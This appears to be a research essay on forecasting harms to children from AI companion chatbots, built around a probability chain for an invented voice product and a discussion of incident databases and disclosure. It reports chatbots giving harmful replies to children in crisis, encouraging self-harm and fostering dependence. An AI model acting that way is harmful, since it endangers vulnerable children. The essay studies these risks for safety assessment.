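Testers need to play a child for weeks as well as for an afternoon. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), who studied 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, point out that a conversation in which every reply obeys the rules can still make a child dependent over several weeks. Someone therefore has to judge the whole conversation, including what the companion chatbot does when the child says goodbye and whether it ever suggests telling a parent.

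A voice product also needs tests with real speech. The toys Common Sense Media tested struggled with different speech patterns, and a companion that mishears a frightened six-year-old may answer cheerfully when the child is asking for help.

Single replies are still worth testing because testers can repeat the tests with little effort. If testers act out 300 crises and get no harmful reply, the true rate is probably below 1 percent, because a 1 percent rate would produce that result only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But a rate just below 1 percent would still produce nearly 100 harmful replies in 10,000 real crises.

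### Choosing comparison cases

The best comparison cases resemble the new product in ways that affect the harm, such as the users' ages, how they talk to it and its safeguards. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that does this matching. The tool describes the product and past incidents by the same eight features, including who the users are and whether they type or speak. It then ranks 2,034 incidents by relevance, based on how closely their features and written descriptions match the product's.

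A language model preferred the tool's choices to those of a generic method in 86 percent of comparisons, and in 85 percent for products that came out later. After watching 21 people use the tool, the team added 13 more features, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards. These results show that the suggested cases look relevant, but not that the new products went on to cause similar harm.

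AI toys are the closest match to the voice companion in users' age and the use of speech. Character.AI is a better guide to attachment, although its users were older. A forecaster also needs to count similar products that caused no known trouble, because a list of incidents leaves them out and can't give a rate by itself. If 20 comparable devices had each been on sale for a year and two had been the subject of a public case, the starting estimate would be a 10 percent chance of a public case in the first year.

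### From use to harm

The forecaster can now estimate each step from owning the product to a public case. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses a similar series of steps to estimate a company's legal costs from copyright infringement. It multiplies a model's failure rate by the share of queries that might trigger the failure, the share of infringements that lead to legal action, and the number of queries a year. With its rough figures, the result is about 0.4 legal cases a year for a medium-sized platform.

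Here is the chain for the voice companion in 2027. A child is in crisis if they are suicidal, self-harming or in danger from someone else. For simplicity, we assume each child has at most one crisis.

| Step | Invented figure | Number in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Children who use the companion | 5 million | 5,000,000 |
| Users who confide in it | 10% | 500,000 |
| Confiding users who have a crisis | 2% | 10,000 |
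| Crises met with a harmful reply | 5% | 500 |
| Harmful replies that become public | 1 in 500 | 1 |

An expected total of one public case doesn't make a case certain. If cases arise independently, the chance of none is e⁻¹, or about 37 percent, and the chance of at least one is

1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63

or about 63 percent.

Doubling any of the five inputs doubles the expected number of cases, so which input matters most depends on how wrong each one could be. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed.

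| Input changed | Invented range | Expected public cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 3 million to 8 million | 0.6 to 1.6 | 45% to 80% |
| Share confiding | 5% to 30% | 0.5 to 3 | 39% to 95% |
| Share in crisis | 1% to 4% | 0.5 to 2 | 39% to 86% |
| Share of harmful replies | 1% to 25% | 0.2 to 5 | 18% to 99% |
| Share becoming public | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50 | 0.1 to 10 | 10% to over 99% |

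The chance of publicity matters most to this forecast, but it doesn't affect how many children get a harmful reply. The rate of harmful replies is the largest source of uncertainty about that number, and the company can measure it before launch and reduce it.

Even 1 in 5,000 may be far too high an estimate of the share of harmful replies that become public. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million American conversations in 2025. They multiplied estimated user numbers by OpenAI's figures for suicidal conversations and bad replies, and assumed that other companies' chatbots performed like ChatGPT. The AI Incident Database listed six individual cases for that year, or about one for every 670,000 of these conversations. At that rate, the companion's 500 harmful replies would have less than a 1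 in 1,000 chance of producing a public case. The true chance is probably higher, because the 4 million include fairly mild failures and a product for small children would attract more reporters.

Parents may also never hear what the companion said. In Common Sense Media's poll, 4 percent of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, and 33 percent were unsure. The charity's testers judged 27 percent of the toys' replies inappropriate. The 4 and 27 percent figures aren't directly comparable because the testers deliberately raised sensitive subjects, but parents who are unsure can't report much. Curio, which makes one of the toys, had already said in NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) that children's safety was its top priority.

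A forecaster who is unsure about an input should work out the chance for each plausible value and then average the chances. If 1 in 5,000, 1 in 500 and 1 in 50 seem equally likely, for example, the chances of at least one public case are about 10, 63 and 100 percent, which average 58 percent. A forecaster who instead averaged the expected numbers of cases would get 3.7, which implies a 98 percent chance, and would be much too confident.

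### The question, the date and the source

Mengesha and colleagues recommend that the question name a population, an event, a period and what exposes people to the harm. For the voice companion, the question could be, "Among children under 13 who tell the companion about a crisis, how many receive a harmful reply in 2027?" Only the company's records could settle that. Outsiders could check a forecast on a different question, such as whether a court filing or an established news outlet will report, by the end of 2029, that the companion gave such a reply to a real child in 2027. The forecaster should also write down what counts as harmful and who will decide.

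Small differences in the wording of a forecasting question can change its result. In a survey described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The organisers did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released both models, and the question asked about initial releases.

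The words "a real child" matter for the same reason. If the forecast were judged by either OECD's incident monitor or the AI Incident Database, one adult with a new account could make it come true. OECD's *Snapchat's My AI Chatbot Gives Harmful Advice to Minors*, a machine-written entry in its monitor, classifies the 2023 tests of My AI as "realized harm", although an adult tester was posing as the 13-year-old girl. OECD's *AI Toys for Children Found to Cause Harmful and Inappropriate Interactions* (2026) treats Common Sense Media's toy tests in much the same way. The only report in AI Incident Database's *Snapchat's My AI Reported for Lacking Protection for Children* (2023) is a tweet by Harris.

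The date for checking a forecast has to allow for reporting delay, which had a median of about six months for the minors' deaths linked to chatbots. Suppose that the harmful replies are spread evenly over 2027 and that half of the cases still unknown become public every six months. The chance that a public case exists is then 37 percent at the end of 2027, 58 percent at the end of 2028 and 62 percent at the end of 2029. If no case has become public by the end of 2027, there is still a 42 percent chance that one from that year will later.

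The forecaster should also set dates for revising the estimate. Three months after launch, the forecaster can replace guesses about the number of users and confiding conversations with the company's actual figures. A new model or a memory feature calls for another revision, since either could change how the companion replies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also recommends updating forecasts with usage data and field tests, including tests of how a system affects users' mental health. The forecaster should keep the old forecasts on record so that revisions don't hide mistakes.

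### Publicity, cause and the health of all users

The 2023 debate often treated three questions as one: whether a case would become public, whether the chatbot had caused it, and whether young people as a whole would be worse off. Marcus's forecast of a death "publicly tied" to a chatbot was about publicity. Readers who replied by citing Goethe were arguing about cause, and Senator Bennet began with national figures on teenage distress.

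The invented companion shows how much the answers can differ. It has a 63 percent chance of a public case. Suppose one in 100 of its harmful replies makes a crisis worse, harming five children in all. If cases became public at random, the one expected public case would have only a 1 percent chance of involving one of those five. The real chance would be higher, because families are more likely to speak out after a terrible outcome. But only the full conversation and the child's history could show what the companion contributed.

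The other 9,500 children in crisis get a reply that isn't harmful. If one in 500 of them finds help they would otherwise have missed, the companion helps 19 children and harms five. If only one in 5,000 does, the companion helps about two and does more harm than good. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis must subtract the harm a system prevents, which nobody can do by counting court cases.

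The chain also leaves out the companion's effects outside a crisis. If 1 percent of the 500,000 children who confide in it slept badly or saw less of their friends because of it, that would be 5,000 children, far more than it helped or harmed in a crisis. The company could look for such effects by choosing at random which families on its waiting list get the device first, then comparing them with those still waiting.

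### How well people anticipate AI harms

People do not reliably anticipate harms unprompted. *That's important, but* (2023) found that computer science researchers thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their work but did not do so proactively. *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology* (2024) argues that people often miss foreseeable harms.

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios about a fictional chatbot, based on real incidents. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in the output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures caused by developers' earlier choices, such as how to collect data. If asked about the voice companion, parents might therefore worry about what it says and overlook a design that rewards long conversations.

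*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared 869 recorded incidents with the risks that developers and researchers had named. Overreliance on AI and loss of human agency, the category closest to dependence on a chatbot, made up 7 percent of the risks researchers named, 0.6 percent of those developers named and 2 percent of the incidents. Both groups gave too little attention to fraud and manipulation. Incident databases are bad at recording slow harms, so the 2 percent doesn't show that researchers worried too much about overreliance.

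Incident databases are useful for learning how products fail, but they are weak evidence of how often. A harm reaches a database only if someone notices it, connects it to AI, keeps a record and tells a person who reports it, and the database then includes the report. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) explains that databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that accumulate are unlikely to appear. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that these records usually reflect reporting behaviour more than how often things happen. Jiao and colleagues found 79 incidents of addiction or compulsive use among children and 316 of sexualisation, but warn against concluding that sexualisation is the more common harm.

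Language models can produce long lists of possible harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, trained a small model on harms reported by 266 news sites in 30 countries. The model covered kinds of harm that the much larger GPT-4 missed. *Farsight* (2024) tested a tool that shows developers relevant incidents and suggests harms while they build an application. Seven raters then judged 989 harms collected in 42 sessions. Both studies scored answers on how plausible or relevant they seemed, regardless of whether the harms ever happened.

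*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) came closer to checking predictions against events by comparing 1,901 AI incidents with the risks the companies involved had disclosed to investors. In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures but only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media.

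Even this test was lenient, since almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. It also started from incidents, so it shows which harms the companies didn't warn about, but not how many of the harms they did warn about never happened. And US law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so their silence doesn't prove that they failed to foresee a harm.

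Forecasts with probabilities are rarer, and few concern ordinary users. In the survey in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, and the median member of the public said 35 percent. That question has a threshold and a deadline, but 50 deaths that happened one at a time in different homes probably wouldn't count. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a completed survey, but that survey was about AI's capabilities.

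### What companies would have to release

Outsiders could replace most of the guesses in the chain if companies published a few figures for each age group: the number of users, the share who confide in the chatbot, and the number of different people who show signs of a crisis over a whole year, not just in a given week. Companies would also have to report how often their detection software raises false alarms and misses real crises.

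Independent clinicians would need to judge a random sample of crisis conversations, including long ones, to measure harmful replies. Companies should also publish how many complaints, injuries and deaths they know about, when each happened and when they learned of it. Researchers could then measure what share of these cases becomes public and how long that takes. OpenAI has released some figures on suicidal conversations, but Mengesha and colleagues found no equivalent for Google's Gemini as of May 2026.

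Existing reporting rules won't fill most of these gaps. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI cover only very large harms, security breaches and loss of control. Companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied.

Companies could publish totals without exposing any child's conversations, and let approved researchers examine the conversations themselves under strict privacy rules. To learn whether users as a whole are better or worse off, researchers would also need families' permission to link product use to health records. Companies should publish their own forecasts before launch, with a figure for every step, so outsiders can later see which estimates were wrong.
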